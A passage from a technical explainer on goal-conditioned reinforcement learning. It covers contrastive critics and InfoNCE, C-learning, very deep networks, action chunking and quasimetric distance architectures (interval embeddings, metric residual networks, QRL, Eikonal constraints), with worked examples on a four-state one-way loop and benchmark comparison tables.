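The even spacing helps with compression. A three-dimensional factorization of the loop's values left the agent stuck three steps from its goal. The table of scores also has rank four, but its smallest layer is a constant, so the best three-dimensional approximation in squared error adds 0.282 to every score, and an agent using it still acts perfectly. The same holds for a discount of 0.99, where subtracting log p(g) removes nearly all of the constant that dominated the table of values. Such scores are hard to learn from samples,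 however, because at that discount one extra step changes the classifier's probability by only about 0.0025, a difference that takes a lot of data to detect.

The critic can compare actions reliably only if the data contains them. If the agent always moves, the data has no examples of staying, so the critic's scores for staying would be guesswork. Suppose the agent very occasionally stays put for one step. With B as the goal, moving from A gives an occupancy of 0.267 and staying at A gives 0.133. At B, staying gives 0.767 and moving gives 0.533. An actor that picks the action with the higher score goes to B and remains there, which is optimal, even though the recorded agent almost never stayed put.

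### InfoNCE and its free offset

The yes-or-no loss has a multiple-choice counterpart called InfoNCE. For each state-action pair in a batch of N, the critic has to pick out the pair's own goal from all N goals:

$$\mathcal{L}_i=\log\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{f_{ij}}\Big)-f_{ii},$$

where f_ij is the score of the i-th state-action pair with the j-th goal, so f_ii is the pair's score with its own goal.

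The best critic is now log p(g | s, a) − log p(g) + c(s, a), where c can be any function of the state and action. Adding the same number to a state-action pair's scores for all goals changes both terms of the loss by the same amount, so the loss can't determine c. But the actor compares actions, and c can differ between them. At A on the loop, moving towards B scores 0.693 more than staying. Adding 1 to all the scores for staying wouldn't change the loss, but the actor would then choose to stay.

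Eysenbach and colleagues deal with this by penalising the square of log Σⱼ exp f(s, a, gⱼ), which keeps c nearly the same for all actions. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call the penalty essential. They also use a symmetric loss, which adds the reverse task of picking the right state-action pair for each goal. The reverse task leaves an offset that depends only on the goal, which does not affect the choice of action. A critic that is optimal for both tasks must have a constant offset.

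### The value of the average policy

Like any occupancy estimated from recordings, p(g | s, a) describes the behaviour that produced them. While collecting the trajectories, the agent was pursuing many different goals, and the critic pools them all. Eysenbach and colleagues express this as the value of an average policy,

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\int \pi(a\mid s,g)\,p(g\mid s)\,dg,$$

where p(g | s) is the probability that the agent had been told to reach g, given that it was in s. The critic estimates how likely this average policy is to end up at g. That is usually lower than the chance for a policy that is actually trying to reach g, and lower still than the optimal value.

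This can also rank actions in the wrong order. Suppose that going left takes the agent to a junction one step from the goal, while going right takes it into a corridor that always leads to the goal in two more steps. At the junction, the recorded agent was usually pursuing another goal and turned towards this one only 10% of the time. Assume that it never reached this goal otherwise, and that it stayed there once it arrived. With a discount of 0.5, the occupancy is 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025 for left and 0.5³ = 0.125 for right. The critic therefore scores right higher, although an agent that went left and then turned towards the goal would have an occupancy of 0.25. New data can correct this, but a fixed dataset can't. The improved actor does turn towards the goal at the junction, and left becomes the better choice once the recorded agent takes that turn more than half the time.

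An earlier algorithm avoids the average. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020), in *C-Learning*, had already trained a classifier to separate future states from random ones, and had derived the same ratio. Their simplest version had the same limitation, so they developed a second one based on the recursion

$$p(g\mid s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,p(s'=g\mid s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[p(g\mid s',a')\big],$$

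where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the current policy would take there if its goal were g. Training needs only single steps. The next state is a positive example with weight 1 − γ, and a random state is a negative example with weight 1. The same random state is also a positive example with weight γw, where w is the classifier's own current estimate of p(g | s′, a′)/p(g). The result is the probability that a policy heading for g gets to g.

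On a continuous grid world where the true probabilities were known, Q-learning with hindsight relabelling had more than three times the prediction error of C-learning when both learned from the current policy's data. Its estimated probabilities also added up to less than one. With data from a different policy, C-learning's error was only 14% lower.

The second version has the drawback that each estimate builds on another estimate, which the 2022 method avoids. In the later comparison by Eysenbach and colleagues, C-learning beat the simpler method on three tasks and did worse on others. Adding the two losses together was consistently among the best options. Pooling all the goals makes the algorithm simpler but doesn't always improve performance.

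### The policy-improvement lemma

If the critic describes the average policy, it isn't obvious that following it makes the agent better at reaching a particular goal. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that it does under three assumptions: states and actions form a finite table, the critic is optimal, and training leaves out certain examples. Suppose the agent was told to reach g but the example uses a later state g′ as the goal. The filter discards the example if

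$$\left|\frac{\pi(\tau\mid g)}{\pi(\tau\mid g')}-1\right|>\epsilon,$$

where τ is the stretch of trajectory between the two states. What remains is experience in which the agent would have behaved almost the same way under either goal, so the average policy is close to the policy for g′. After one round of training, the new policy's value for every goal is at least the old policy's value minus 2γε/(1 − γ).

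This guarantee is weak for realistic settings. With a discount of 0.99, the subtracted term is 198ε. The values are probabilities and can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.005. The filter would then have to discard every stretch whose probability differs by more than half a percent between the two goals. The researchers also found that the filter can hurt performance, so they left it out of their main experiments. The lemma therefore doesn't cover the algorithm that people use, and the case for that algorithm rests on experiments.

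### The 2022 experiments

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot arms that had to reach a point, push an object or move a block from one bin to another, and on two mazes. They mainly compared it with an actor-critic agent with hindsight relabelling, an agent that imitates relabelled trajectories, and a model that predicts future states directly. When the agents received joint angles and positions, only contrastive learning solved the bin task. The predictive model did best in a maze with a four-legged "ant" robot, where the goal was a pair of coordinates.

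The tasks were harder when the input was 64×64-pixel images. Contrastive learning did better than the other methods on the three most difficult ones. It succeeded less than half the time at pushing and bin-picking with one of the arms, but the other methods made no progress. The actor-critic agent still did worse than contrastive learning when given data augmentation or an extra representation-learning loss. An agent that did well on one scene could fail when the scene changed. One agent's success rate at pushing an object was 78% in the original scene, 73% when the object's colour changed, and 0% when the table's colour changed.

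The researchers also trained on fixed AntMaze datasets from the D4RL benchmark, adding the usual imitation term to the actor's objective. The table gives success rates in percent. GCBC is the imitation agent, and TD3+BC and IQL learn values by bootstrapping.

| Maze and dataset | GCBC | TD3+BC | IQL | Contrastive, 2 critics | Contrastive, 5 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-maze | 65.4 | 78.6 | 87.5 | 81.9 | 79.8 |
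| U-maze, diverse | 60.9 | 71.4 | 62.2 | 75.4 | 77.6 |
| Medium, play | 58.1 | 10.6 | 71.2 | 71.5 | 72.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 67.3 | 3.0 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 71.5 |
| Large, play | 32.4 | 0.2 | 39.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Large, diverse | 36.9 | 0.0 | 47.5 | 49.3 | 54.1 |

Contrastive learning came first on five of the six datasets. On the medium mazes its lead over IQL was within the variation between runs, so the results on the large mazes are more convincing. The comparison also somewhat favours contrastive learning, since neither TD3+BC nor IQL relabelled goals.

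### An inner product or a distance

Many later versions replace the inner product with a negative straight-line distance, f(s, a, g) = −‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖. The two are closely related, since

$$-\tfrac12\lVert\varphi-\psi\rVert^2=\varphi^\top\psi-\tfrac12\lVert\varphi\rVert^2-\tfrac12\lVert\psi\rVert^2.$$

An inner product can reproduce any negative squared distance if the embeddings have two extra dimensions to hold their squared lengths. A negative squared distance can't reproduce every inner product, because it is never positive. This restriction is milder than it looks, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change the InfoNCE loss, and a large batch pushes the scores down anyway.

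A more important difference is that a distance-based score is highest when the action's embedding equals ψ(g), while an inner product can always be increased by moving the embedding further in the direction of ψ(g). Using a distance also leaves less freedom in the coordinates, since stretching φ and shrinking ψ by the same factor preserves inner products but changes distances.

A straight-line distance can fit the one-way loop, even though it is the same in both directions, because φ and ψ are separate encoders and a constant offset does no harm. Distances of 2, 3, 4 and 5 times ln 2 for goals 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps away fit the loop exactly. If the score for a goal zero steps away had to be exactly 0, φ(A) and ψ(A) would coincide, as would φ(B) and ψ(B), and the distance from A to B would have to equal the distance from B to A. A distance between states that itself depends on direction requires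 a quasimetric.

Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared these options on JaxGCRL, their benchmark of eight simulated environments. It runs entirely on a graphics processor, up to 22 times faster than the original contrastive code. In the main comparison, with 50 million steps of experience per run, contrastive learning beat standard actor-critic agents, with and without relabelling, in most environments. Its default critic was a negative distance. (The formula in the main text lacks the minus sign, but the appendix includes it.)

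Distances and inner products clearly beat cosine similarity, which is the inner product of vectors scaled to length 1. Without a further scale factor, cosine scores can only span 2, which is too narrow even for the loop's scores, which span 2.08. The straight-line distance kept agents near the goal for much longer than the other options, perhaps because it reaches a minimum of zero when the state and goal embeddings match, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation. No option was best on every task. With 300 million steps, the distance was best on three locomotion tasks, but the inner product was best when the ant had to push a ball to a target. Distances also did poorly on a task in which a robot arm pushes an object. Results varied widely between runs.

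The choice of loss has also changed. In a comparison of ten losses, variants of InfoNCE did best, and the yes-or-no loss from 2022 was one of the weakest. The derivation of the ratio still holds for that loss, so the right optimum is evidently not enough to make a loss train well.

### Networks with up to 1,024 layers

Most reinforcement learning agents use networks with two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) made the actor and both of the critic's encoders much deeper. They kept training stable with normalisation and shortcut connections that carry input past a block of layers. The critic's score was a negative distance, and the loss was InfoNCE. For five of the ten tasks, the table shows how many of the 1,000 steps in an episode the agent spent near its goal.

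| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |

In the U-shaped humanoid maze, performance kept improving up to 1,024 layers. Only the critic's encoders were that deep. The researchers kept the actor at 512 layers because its training became unstable. Training on this task took about 3 hours with 4 layers and 134 hours with 1,024. Depth also helped more than width. On the three tasks they compared, 8 layers of 256 units did better than 4 layers of 2,048. Bootstrapped agents did not improve beyond four layers.

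In a maze where the ant has to start by walking away from its goal, the shallow critic gave high scores to places that were close in a straight line, even behind a wall. The 64-layer critic gave high scores along the route. Deeper networks therefore seem to learn a geometry that better reflects the distance the ant has to travel.

Better exploration could have produced the same improvement, since a better agent collects better data. Wang and colleagues separated the effect of exploration from that of depth by having one agent collect the data while a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. Depth therefore helps, but only with data that covers enough of the environment. This may be part of why the gains mostly disappeared on fixed datasets, where performance fell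 sharply on two of three tasks as depth went from 4 to 64 layers and improved slightly on the third.

### Scoring several actions at once

The optimal score has two parts:

$$\log\frac{p(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)}=\log\frac{p(g\mid s)}{p(g)}+\log\frac{p(g\mid s,a)}{p(g\mid s)}.$$

The first term depends only on the state, so only the second matters for choosing an action. The second is often small, because knowing one action that lasts a fraction of a second barely helps predict where the agent will be much later. A critic can therefore classify well and still compare actions poorly.

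Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026), in *Three Steps at a Time*, give the critic a sequence of actions, φ(s, a₁, …, a_H)ᵀψ(g), and have the actor output a whole sequence. The goals come from the same geometric distribution as before. In relative terms, sequences of three actions raised the success rate by an average of 93.1% across 11 JaxGCRL tasks and by 31.7% on 18 offline manipulation datasets from the OGBench benchmark. The offline gains were uneven. Average success rose from 9% to 34% on puzzle tasks with noisy data but fell from 29% to 28% on those with clean data. On one noisy block-moving task, success fell from 86% to 74%.

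To find out what the extra actions contribute, Korniak and colleagues measured how often the critic picked the true future state out of a batch. Adding one action to a critic that received only the state raised accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points, and adding 30 actions instead raised it by about 9.5. But the agent's success rate peaked at about 72% with five actions and was close to zero with 30. Compressing the 30-action critic into one that scores five actions brought success back to about 50%, so the 30-action critic did contain useful information that the actor couldn't use.

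The researchers also compressed chunked critics into single-action critics on three datasets, and the resulting agents still beat the standard method by roughly 30% to 100% for most of training. Better embeddings therefore account for part of the gain on fixed datasets. Carrying out the whole action sequence also matters when agents collect their own data. In that setting, agents that chose a new sequence at every step did worse than standard contrastive learning.

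Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PRTS*, use the same inner product to pretrain a large vision-language model for robots on 167 billion tokens, with written instructions as the goals. An instruction isn't a state that the robot passes through, so it can't be sampled from later in a demonstration. The loss instead weights each moment of the demonstration by γ^(T−t), where T − t is the number of steps left until the task is complete. For a deterministic expert, they prove that the best inner product is the log of the expert's value plus an offset that depends only on the instruction. As before, this is the value of the policy that produced the data. The model achieved state-of-the-art results on several simulated benchmarks and a set of 14 real-world tasks. A separate module, trained to imitate demonstrations, produces the final actions, so the inner product affects behaviour only through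 the representations that this module receives.

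## Distances that differ by direction

Contrastive critics usually give a state two embeddings, one for when it is the starting point and one for when it is the goal. If a single encoder handles both roles, the distances between its vectors form a map of the environment, and an agent can combine short trips on the map into estimates for long ones. But travel times often differ by direction, as on the one-way loop, and an ordinary distance can't represent this because it is the same both ways.

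### Metrics, quasimetrics and optimal costs

A metric assigns a distance of zero or more to every pair of points. The distance from a point to itself is zero, the distance is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality,

$$d(x,z)\le d(x,y)+d(y,z).$$

A quasimetric keeps all of this except the symmetry.

The lowest cost of getting from x to z always obeys the triangle inequality. An agent heading for z can go through y, so the lowest cost from x to z is at most the lowest cost from x to y plus the lowest cost from y to z. The lowest cost is therefore a quasimetric in every environment, whether or not moves are reversible.

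Conversely, Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* that every quasimetric d on a set of states gives the optimal goal-reaching costs of some environment. Such an environment can be built with one action per destination, where the action for y takes the agent straight from x to y at a cost of d(x, y). By the triangle inequality, no detour costs less than the direct move, so the optimal cost is d. Restricting the search to quasimetrics therefore keeps every function that could be the optimal costs of an environment and excludes all others. With only one goal there is no such restriction, because any function of the state can be an optimal value.

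All of this assumes optimal behaviour. Suppose instead that an agent on the loop moves on when its goal is the next state but stays put when its goal is two steps away. It gets from A to B and from B to C in one step each, but never gets from A to C. These step counts break the triangle inequality, so they aren't a quasimetric.

The loop's costs still obey the triangle inequality when discounted to 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75. In *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove this for optimal discounted Q-values in general, including in environments where the attempt continues after the agent reaches its goal. If the agent can't stay at the goal in such an environment, the cost from the goal to itself is above zero, so the values satisfy the triangle inequality but aren't strictly a quasimetric.

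### Fitting the loop

Going from A to B takes one step and going from B to A takes three, but a symmetric distance has to use one number for both. The number with the smallest squared error is the average, 2. A and C are already two steps apart in both directions. Every other pair also averages 2, so the best symmetric fit puts all four states at distance 2 from one another, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

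An agent at A with C as its goal can't use this map to choose between moving to B and staying at A, because the distance to C is 2 either way. It can tell which action is better only when the goal is the next state, because moving then reduces the distance to 0.

Two separate encoders combined by an inner product can express the asymmetry but don't guarantee the triangle inequality. Suppose such a critic has learned that B is one step from A and C is one step from B. It could still estimate 50 steps from A to C, a pair that may never have come up in training. A quasimetric would limit the estimate to 2.

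A different code gives the right distances with only one vector per state. Describe each state by its distances from A, B, C and D:

| State | from A | from B | from C | from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

To get the distance from s to g, subtract the entries for s from the entries for g and take the largest positive difference:

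$$d(s,g)=\max_k\,\big(c_k(g)-c_k(s)\big)_+,$$

where c_k(s) is the k-th entry for state s, and (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. From A to B the differences are 1, −3, 1 and 1, so the distance is 1. From B to A they are −1, 3, −1 and −1, so the distance is 3.

This works for any finite quasimetric. Each entry k corresponds to a state, called a landmark. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the landmark to g is at most its distance to s plus d(s, g), so the first distance minus the second can't exceed d(s, g). The difference equals d(s, g) when the landmark is s itself. The code for a goal is therefore its dual representation, the list of distances to it from every state.

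With fewer landmarks, the formula can underestimate distances but never overestimate them. If we drop D from the code, eleven of the twelve distances on the loop are still correct, but the distance from D to C becomes 0 instead of 3. An agent at D whose goal is C would then stay at D.

### Network architectures that guarantee a quasimetric

The code can be learned by a neural network instead of computed from known distances. One encoder turns every state into a vector, and a fixed formula computes the distance between two vectors. If the formula is a quasimetric, the estimated distances obey the triangle inequality no matter what the encoder has learned. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) uses this design because it removes the constraint that takes the most computation from the training problem.

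Wang and Isola (2022), in *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings*, arrange each vector as a grid with k rows and l columns. For vectors u and v, row i gives the distance

$$d_i(u,v)=\Big|\bigcup_{j=1}^{l}\big[u_{ij},\,\max(u_{ij},v_{ij})\big]\Big|.$$

Each entry that is larger in v than in u contributes the interval from its value in u to its value in v, and d_i is the total length these intervals cover, with overlaps counted once. If a row of u is (0, 1, 5) and the same row of v is (2, 3, 4), the first two entries contribute the intervals from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3, and the last contributes nothing, so d_i from u to v is 3. From v to u, only the last entry contributes, with the interval from 4 to 5, so d_i is 1.

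The triangle inequality holds because a point between u_ij and w_ij lies between u_ij and v_ij or between v_ij and w_ij. The intervals from u to v and from v to w therefore together cover everything the intervals from u to w cover.

The rows can be combined by summing them or by taking a weighted average of their maximum and mean. With a single column and all the weight on the maximum, the second method is the landmark rule, so it can represent any finite quasimetric exactly. On bounded continuous spaces, it can approximate any continuous quasimetric as closely as desired if the vectors are long enough.

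The metric residual network of Liu and colleagues adds a symmetric distance to a one-way part:

$$d(x,y)=\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert+\max_i\,\big(h_i(x)-h_i(y)\big)_+.$$

φ and h are learned networks. The one-way part is again the landmark rule, with the subtraction reversed because h stands for distances to the landmarks. The researchers expected the symmetric part to speed up learning and the one-way part to make the result accurate. They tested this in a square where the agent moves freely in a strip but can't move down elsewhere. After training on 20 distances, the symmetric part alone couldn't fit the true distances well, and the full network's error fell as they widened the strip, which made the distances more symmetric. The full network also learned from less data than the other critic architectures across 12 standard simulated tasks.

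Wang and Isola point out that the original implementation squared the symmetric part, which breaks the triangle inequality. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances of the two shorter steps add up to only 2. Removing the square fixed this and improved the results. The critic of Liu and colleagues also encodes state-action pairs with one network and state-goal pairs with another, so the triangle inequality holds between the encoded vectors but not necessarily between the original states.

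### Why an ordinary network can fail

A network that takes the concatenated start and goal as input can represent any quasimetric, but Wang and Isola (2022) prove in *On the Learning and Learnability of Quasimetrics* that a broad class of learning algorithms can fail badly at learning one from examples.

The proof uses two small training sets. In both, the distance from x to z is a large number c, and the distance from w to z is 1.

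1. One set also has a distance of 1 from x to y. By the triangle inequality, the distance from y to z must then be at least c − 1.
2. The other set instead has a distance of 1 from y to w. Going through w then takes 2, so the distance from y to z must be at most 2.
3. Each set includes decoy points, y′ and w′, in place of the missing connections. Swapping y with y′ and w with w′ whenever they appear as destinations turns one set into the other. The question "how far is it from y to z?" stays the same, because y appears there as a starting point.
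4. An algorithm that treats the two inputs as one generic vector makes the same prediction for y to z in both cases, and for large c it must be wrong in at least one of them.

The algorithm has no information that y as a starting point and y as a destination are the same place. Using a single encoder for both roles builds this fact into the model.

The theorem covers nearest-neighbour prediction, a standard form of linear regression, and neural networks in an idealised limit of extreme width. For suitable quasimetrics, a random training set leads to an arbitrarily bad fit or an arbitrarily large violation of the triangle inequality with probability close to one half or more, unless it contains almost all pairs or very few. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't predict how an ordinary network will do on a typical problem. Experiments confirmed that real networks fail on the construction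 used in the theorem. In another test, with three points, the training data restricted the one missing distance to between 28 and 31. Ordinary networks fitted the training data but often predicted values far outside that range, while a quasimetric network consistently stayed within it.

On a large real graph, the ordinary network did much better than the worst case. Wang and Isola trained several architectures to predict the number of clicks between web pages in a graph of 685,230 pages and 7.6 million links. The table gives their squared errors on discounted distances for held-out pairs.

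| Architecture | Error (thousandths) |
|---|---|
| Interval embedding, rows added | 1.08 |
| Interval embedding, maximum and mean | 1.49 |
| Concatenated network with a penalty for triangle violations | 2.81 |
| Concatenated network | 3.09 |
| Metric residual network, corrected | 6.88 |
| Best symmetric embedding | 17.6 |
| Inner product of two encoders | 48.1 |

The interval embeddings were clearly the most accurate, but the concatenated network beat the metric residual network, so a guaranteed triangle inequality doesn't ensure a good fit. Penalizing violations helped only a little. The inner product did worst by far, although it can represent the same distances in principle.

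### Learning by pushing states apart

A quasimetric architecture still needs a training method. Q-learning and actor-critic methods pass through many intermediate estimates on the way to the optimal values, and those estimates needn't be quasimetrics. Wang and colleagues argue that forcing them into a quasimetric can therefore hinder learning. Their alternative, quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), has no bootstrapping. It looks for the quasimetric that solves

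$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{s,g}\big[d_\theta(s,g)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d_\theta(s,s')\le c(s,s')\;\text{ for every observed transition,}$$

where c is the cost of the transition, usually 1. The constraint caps the distance between neighbouring states, and the objective pushes random pairs of states as far apart as the caps allow.

On the loop, the data cap the distances from A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A at 1 each. Training increases the distance from B to A, but by the triangle inequality it can't exceed the sum of the three capped distances along the path through C and D, so it stops at 3, the correct value. Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains until the shortest chain is taut.

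The triangle inequality is essential because without it, nothing would limit the distance between states that aren't neighbours. Asymmetry matters too, because if the distance were symmetric, the one-step limit from D to A would also apply from A to D. An agent at A trying to reach D would then appear to be one step from its goal, and moving to B would appear to take it further away, so it would stay at A.

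QRL can combine pieces of different trajectories. A contrastive critic can score a slow corridor higher than a quick route through a junction if the recorded agent seldom turned towards the goal there. In QRL, a single recording of that turn caps the distance from the junction to the goal at 1, however rarely the agent took it.

The recovery theorem guarantees that the solution equals the optimal cost for almost every pair of states if the search covers all quasimetrics and the data cover the environment well enough. A second version allows for approximate networks and caps that are too loose by up to ε. The length of a route of n unit-cost steps can then be overestimated by nε, so the estimates are larger by a known factor of 1 + ε. After correcting for this factor, the error is at most √ε for most pairs, though the guaranteed share of pairs shrinks as typical distances grow.

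In practice, the algorithm enforces the caps only on average, using a penalty whose coefficient adjusts during training. It also gives less emphasis to distances that are already large, because otherwise the network's weights keep growing. A second network predicts the embedding of the next state, and the actor learns to choose actions whose predicted embedding is close to the goal's. By the triangle inequality, if the predicted embedding is within δ of the true one in both directions, the distance to any goal is off by at most δ, however far away the goal is.

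### Results in MountainCar, mazes and robot tasks

In MountainCar, a car has to reach the top of a hill, and gravity and momentum make most trips hard to reverse. Wang and colleagues divided the car's positions and velocities into a 160×160 grid to compute the true distances, and collected data by taking random actions. They scored each agent on reaching the hilltop and on reaching nine other states, using a scale on which a perfect planner that knows the environment scores 100.

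| Method | Hilltop | Nine other goals |
|---|---|---|
| QRL | 95.9 | 85.6 |
| QRL with a symmetric distance | 96.1 | 73.3 |
| Q-learning with relabelling | 89.3 | 22.1 |
| The same, with a quasimetric | 96.3 | 85.5 |
| Contrastive | 83.9 | 53.8 |
| Contrastive, with a quasimetric | 83.9 | 72.3 |

A symmetric distance was good enough for the hilltop goal but not for the varied goals. Most of the improvement seems to come from the architecture, since Q-learning with a quasimetric did as well as QRL, but the Q-learning version learned more slowly and its map of values missed fine detail. A perfect planner limited to the recorded transitions scored 69.2 on the hilltop goal and 75.9 on the varied goals. QRL did better than this planner with the same data, so its networks must have generalised to transitions outside the data.

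On recorded data from three simulated mazes, QRL averaged 142 for a fixed goal, on a scale where 100 matches a hand-written controller. Contrastive learning averaged 62, and a method with 64 critics averaged 106. The recorded agents hadn't been trying to reach that goal, which puts contrastive learning at a disadvantage because its critic evaluates their average behaviour. For random goals, QRL's lead over contrastive learning was much smaller, 163 to 151. In the smallest maze with a fixed goal, QRL scored lower than contrastive learning, 72 to 95, although both scores varied widely between runs.

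The objective mattered more when agents collected their own data with a simulated robot arm. Given joint angles and positions as input, only QRL and contrastive learning mastered pushing an object and sliding it to a distant target. QRL needed about a fifth as much experience as contrastive learning for pushing and a little over a third as much for sliding. A standard actor-critic agent with a quasimetric critic performed among the worst, even though Q-learning with a quasimetric had done well in MountainCar. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the actor, because the critic must estimate the costs of a policy that isn't optimal yet, and those costs may not form a quasimetric.

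### Symmetric embeddings and directions

Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024), in *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, accept a symmetric distance in exchange for a simpler geometry. A Hilbert space is a vector space with an inner product that defines its distances, such as ordinary Euclidean space. They use one encoder for states and goals alike, with

$$V(s,g)=-\lVert\phi(s)-\phi(g)\rVert,$$

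and train it by bootstrapping. The loss penalises underestimates of value more than overestimates, which pushes the estimates towards the best outcomes in the data.

They acknowledge that this can't be exact. One reason is the symmetry, and another is that training uses discounted costs, whereas the distances are meant to count steps. Some symmetric environments don't fit in a Hilbert space either. If the agent can go round the loop in both directions, A and C are two steps apart, and B and D are each one step from both. In a Hilbert space, B and D must then both lie halfway between A and C, so they coincide, although they should be two steps apart.

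In return, the space has directions. Park and colleagues train a policy π(a | s, z) for every unit vector z, rewarding it for moving the state embedding along z:

$$r(s,z,s')=\langle\phi(s')-\phi(s),\,z\rangle.$$

To reach a goal, the agent sets z to the direction from φ(s) to φ(g). For other rewards, it can find a suitable z by linear regression on a sample of rewarded transitions. An interval embedding has no comparable direction.

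A theorem guarantees that heading straight for the goal's embedding is optimal if 4ε_e + ε_d < 1, where ε_e is the largest error in any distance, in steps, and ε_d bounds the error in the policy's movements. The theorem therefore requires every distance to be accurate to within a quarter of a step. On the one-way loop, any symmetric distance is wrong by at least one full step for some pair of states, so the theorem can't apply.

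Approximate embeddings can still work well. The agent reached 46% and 49% of its goals on two datasets from a large ant maze, while a standard goal-conditioned method reached 56% on both. On a dataset where a robot arm operates kitchen objects, it scored 64% and the standard method 56%. In larger ant mazes, it scored much lower than the standard method when heading straight for the goal, but higher when aiming for intermediate states. It also had the best overall score of nine methods on tasks where the agent receives a reward function only after training. A symmetric distance is most plausible in settings like these mazes, where an agent can usually go back the way it came about as easily.

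### Later comparisons on OGBench

Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, found that QRL's results differed sharply across the OGBench datasets. The table gives success rates in percent. GCIVL learns values by bootstrapping with a concatenated network. LAVL, their method, also learns by bootstrapping, but it uses the distance between separate state and goal embeddings and adds a high-level policy that chooses intermediate goals.

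| Task | QRL | GCIVL | Contrastive | LAVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze | 68 | 0 | 27 | 91 |
| Ant, giant maze | 14 | 0 | 16 | 85 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 1 | 0 | 3 | 83 |
| Robot arm, one cube | 5 | 53 | 19 | 83 |
| Robot arm, scene with several objects | 5 | 42 | 19 | 88 |

To find the cause, Kang and colleagues swapped architectures and objectives. In an ant maze, GCIVL's concatenated network gave high values to places near the goal in a straight line but across a wall from it. An interval embedding reduced this error, even with GCIVL's training method. QRL's objective failed completely with an ordinary network, as expected, because its caps rely on the triangle inequality. On the manipulation tasks, QRL's success was near zero, but GCIVL with an interval embedding still learned something, so the problem there lies mainly in QRL's objective. The interval embedding also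 tended to do worse than GCIVL's plain network on those tasks.

LAVL doesn't guarantee the triangle inequality between states. When the researchers replaced its two-encoder distance with an interval embedding, a metric residual network or a Hilbert embedding, success on the several-object scene fell from 88% to below 20%. On the giant ant maze, all of these versions did about equally well. A two-encoder distance can't fit the one-way loop exactly if being at the goal must have a value of zero, but it learned better than architectures that can. Kang and colleagues conclude that learned values generalise well because states and goals have separate embeddings, not because of the quasimetric property.

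Very long routes are difficult for most of these methods. In *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) checked values along near-optimal trajectories of 250 to 2,000 steps. Bootstrapped values were accurate close to the goal, but further away a state often had a higher value than one nearer to the goal. Their remedy updates values over several recorded steps at a time, without a quasimetric. It reached 92% in the giant humanoid maze in the tests of Kang and colleagues.

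### Deterministic dynamics and continuous time

The triangle inequality holds for optimal expected costs even when outcomes are random, but QRL's caps assume deterministic outcomes. If an action reaches a state only once in a hundred tries, one recorded success caps the distance at one step, far below the average number needed. Wang and colleagues derived QRL for deterministic environments, although it also did well with camera images, which hide part of the state and so make outcomes look random.

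The caps also apply only to recorded transitions. Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning*, replaced them with a condition on how steeply the distance changes at any state:

1. In a short time Δt, an action a moves the agent from s to s′ = s + f(s, a)Δt, where f is its velocity. By the triangle inequality, d(s, g) ≤ Δt + d(s′, g).
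2. For small Δt, d(s′, g) is approximately d(s, g) + ∇ₛd(s, g)ᵀf(s, a)Δt. Substituting this and dividing by Δt gives 0 ≤ 1 + ∇ₛd(s, g)ᵀf(s, a).
3. For the best action this becomes an equality, a case of the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation from control theory.
4. If the agent can move at speed 1 in any direction, the best direction is the one in which the distance falls fastest, and the equation reduces to

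$$\lVert\nabla_s d(s,g)\rVert=1.$$

This is the Eikonal equation. Training still pushes states apart, but it now needs only sampled states and goals, not recorded transitions, so the condition can be applied in many more places. A robot with a map could sample its training states directly from the free space.

The drawback is that the condition contains no information about what the agent's actions do. On a continuous one-way track, distance changes at rate 1 per unit of track whether the permitted direction is clockwise or anticlockwise, so the distances for both directions satisfy the same equation. The theory excludes this case because the distance jumps from zero to a full lap just past the goal. Giammarino and Qureshi acknowledge that their assumption won't suit every environment. They combined the method with a high-level policy that sets intermediate goals, and reported state-of-the-art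 results on OGBench navigation and consistent improvements over QRL on manipulation.

*Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) reintroduces the dynamics. Its motivating example resembles parallel parking. A vehicle can turn and drive forwards or backwards, but it can't move sideways. If it turns, drives forwards, turns back and reverses, for a time Δt each, it ends up facing the same way but displaced sideways by (Δt)². The total time is τ = 4Δt, so the displacement is τ²/16 and the average sideways speed is τ/16. This speed approaches zero as τ shrinks, so a condition on instantaneous motion misses the sideways movement.

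Their method, ReQRL, therefore looks at the set R_τ(s) of displacements that the agent can achieve from s in a fixed time τ, and requires

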